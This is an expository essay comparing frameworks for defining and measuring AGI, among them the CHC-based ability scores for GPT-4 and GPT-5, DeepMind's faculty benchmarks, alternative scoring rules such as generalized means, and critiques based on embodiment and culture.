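*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from over a century of intelligence testing. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating digits backwards are usually also good at sorting words in their heads, both tests probably depend on working memory.

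Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total. For each one, the table gives a sample task and the points out of 10 that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the main aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
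| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
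| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models got zero for storing new memories because their weights stayed fixed and each new session began without a record of the last.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. A newer model would probably score higher in several areas. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves inferring an unstated rule, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of whole games without instructions.

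However, that improvement would add only one point. Adaptation and planning are worth 1% each, the same as musical judgement. The ten abilities don't include completing a long project without supervision, so this definition barely measures autonomy.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who had helped write the definition, and Hiscott (2025) estimated how hard it would be to gain the missing marks. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed and factual recall. On one test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later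 wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Ten faculties and a human yardstick

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, dated March 2026, lists eight basic faculties. Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning have their everyday meanings. Generation is the ability to produce speech, text, movements or computer commands. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the others at once.

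The framework compares a system with people in three steps. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tests, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, without combining the percentages into an overall score.

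According to the framework, a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (1/2 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but the standard is still harder to meet than "at least half of the sample" suggests.

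The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't exist yet for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to build such tests when it announced the framework. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, lists executive functions as another faculty for which the organisers wanted tests.

Separate tests would also miss failures to combine faculties. An agent might do well on a planning test and a memory test, yet forget its plan halfway through a job. The framework therefore calls for tests of several faculties together and trials of complete tasks before deployment. According to the framework, researchers still have to show how well scores on the ten faculties predict performance in real jobs.

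### The lists side by side

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that starts from the weaknesses of current AI instead of human tests and arrives at five requirements. The table matches these with the two lists of ten. Its last column is a rough judgement of which narrow systems already supply each ability, based on hand-built fixed-policy systems such as Remote Agent and passive learners such as a pretrained language model.

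| What the system must do | 2025 definition | DeepMind's faculties | Five-part survey | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know facts and use language | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, memory retrieval | Memory, generation | No separate entry | Passive learners |
| Interpret sights and sounds | Visual and auditory processing | Perception | Environment interaction | Passive learners |
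| Act on its surroundings | Hardly covered | Generation | Environment interaction | Fixed-policy systems |
| Plan and pursue a goal | Planning (1%) | Executive functions | Goal-directed autonomy | Fixed-policy systems |
| Keep track of the current task | Working memory | Attention, executive functions | Persistent state modelling | Fixed-policy systems |
| Respond in time | Speed | Measured separately | No separate entry | Both |
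| Reason about new problems | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving | No separate entry | Both, in part |
| Understand other people | Theory of mind (2%) | Social cognition | No separate entry | Passive learners, in part |
| Explore to discover unknown rules | Adaptation (1%), in part | Learning, problem solving | Learning and adaptation | Neither |
| Keep what it learns on the job | Memory storage | Learning, memory | Learning and adaptation | Neither, unless people retrain it |
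| Judge and control its own thinking | Avoiding false recall (4%), in part | Metacognition | Self-monitoring and control | Neither in full |

The last row is a borderline case. A good spam filter reports a confidence level, and Remote Agent put the spacecraft in a safe state when it couldn't repair a fault. But the filter can't look for more evidence when its confidence is low, and Remote Agent didn't detect the fault in its own software.

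To explore and learn on the job, a system must learn from its actions and use what it learns to choose the next ones. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration directly, along with modelling, goal-setting and planning. The last three rows of the table account for at most 15% of the marks in the 2025 definition, so a system could score 85% without any of those capabilities.

### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

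A system with nine abilities at 100 and one at 0 has an average of 90. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Both rules belong to one family:

M = [(s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

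| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average and the geometric mean give similar scores when a system's weaknesses are mild, but very different scores when it lacks an ability entirely, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. They also differ in which improvements raise the score most. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 would lift its average from 57 to 60 but its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

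*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that an average hides failures that would cripple a system. Fourati instead computes the generalized mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with GPT-5's 58% under the first version of the definition. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason to treat percentages on two such different scales as comparable.

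The method's result also depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39, and one billionth about 8.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection to averages, warning that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Khoja and Hiscott similarly say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability. Yet Khoja forecasts the average score, which could reach 95% even if a model scored only 50% on one ability.

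The choice of definition can also change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions it applies, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It failed under three others, and it could not be settled under the fifth, based on economic effects, because there was not enough evidence about whether AI was replacing workers.

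### When one ability can make up for another

The right scoring rule depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs a random selection of the ten abilities. If tasks need one ability each, the system with nine perfect abilities and one missing completes 90% of them, which matches its average. If they need three each, it completes 70%. If they need all ten, it completes none, which matches the geometric mean. Real work probably lies between these extremes, so neither rule is right for all of it.

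This calculation assumes that the system can't work around its weakness. People often can. For example, someone with a poor memory can keep a diary. One ability can make up for another if it supplies the same information or result quickly enough, and with few enough resources, for the task. In Lencevicius's experiment, looking made up for forgetting a fact, but only while the fact was still visible.

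Reasoning can make up for poor vision in a similar way. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, but somebody had to write the descriptions. Extra reasoning also takes time that some tasks don't allow.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a misleading impression of generality. A system might reread a long context instead of storing memories, or search a database instead of recalling information reliably. Rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

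*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* counts workarounds more readily. It evaluates what a system accomplishes rather than how, and recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. But a history test taken with internet access measures searching instead of memory. The framework partly addresses this by giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

A 2026 agent could score very differently on memory under the two approaches. An agent that keeps good notes might recall yesterday's conversation perfectly while its weights stay fixed. For predicting what the agent can do, it seems best to count the notes, but to test them over the length of a real job and give credit only for as long as they work.

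### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can indicate a lot about a person. The reasons may include health, schooling and the way human brains develop, which may not apply to software. For example, a person who can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally probably has an excellent working memory, but a calculator's ability to do so is not evidence that it has any other ability.

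For example, on reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding people's beliefs, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation. Someone who knew only the first three results would have expected it to do well on induction and adaptation too.

Researchers also derive different lists from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds a domain for sensing and movement, and scores memory and speed separately from generality. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce the ten abilities to two: reasoning in new situations and knowledge gained from experience. This suits their mathematical model but would be a poor test of generality.

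The lists can be useful even if they don't describe how a machine works inside. A system that can't remember a customer from one day to the next will fail at some jobs, whatever the cause. If abilities aren't correlated in machines, evaluators have more reason to test each one separately, because they can't infer one from another. But machine abilities aren't entirely unrelated. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose together as the computation used in pretraining increased.

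This reply justifies using human abilities as a checklist, but it doesn't show that ten categories are enough or that each should count for 10%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines may develop others that people lack. Some machines can already sense distances with lasers, for example.

### Requirements at different levels

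In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) objects to putting all the requirements on one list of mental abilities. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to arrive at 23 constraints on general intelligence. Some concern computation, such as reasoning about causes, while others concern having a body, inheriting a culture, taking part in institutions, and dealing with people whose interests conflict.

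One of these constraints is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that lacks it to someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown words. Another constraint is cultural transmission. People copy and improve what earlier generations learned, which means that much of what a clever person can do depends on a very large group of people, most of whom are no longer alive.

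Bakshi argues that the constraints can't be reduced to one another, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the sciences. A contract, for instance, can be ink on paper, a computer file or a spoken promise. No physical description covers all contracts and nothing else, so law needs categories of its own. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in the design of AI systems nor merely making current models larger can produce AGI, because progress at one level isn't in itself progress at the others.

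That conclusion doesn't follow, because Fodor's argument is about how sciences explain things, and one process can still produce features that need separate explanations. Biology has its own categories, such as predator and parasite, yet an exact physical copy of a wolf would also be a predator. Similarly, training one model on varied enough text and tasks might improve both its causal reasoning and its understanding of contracts, even though computer science and law describe those abilities differently.

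The general model that controlled a robot arm is also a counterexample to the case for embodiment, because it had learned from text and images without ever having a body. If its words had no connection to objects, it is hard to see how it could have moved objects as instructed. But the task was simple, and someone had to describe the available movements to the model. A defender of embodiment could fairly say that this falls far short of a child's understanding of the physical world.

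Bakshi acknowledges that the 23 constraints are only candidates, that some may prove reducible after all, and that human intelligence is the only example available. Having only one example makes it very hard to distinguish what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have, so Bakshi offers five predictions that tests could refute.

The point about culture is harder to answer with a longer list. Language models learn a lot of human culture from their training text, and Axiom's agents corrected an old proof that other mathematicians can now build on. But testing a system on one day can't show whether the system contributes to shared knowledge over many years, or whether people can rely on its promises. Evaluators would have to observe it working among people for a long time.
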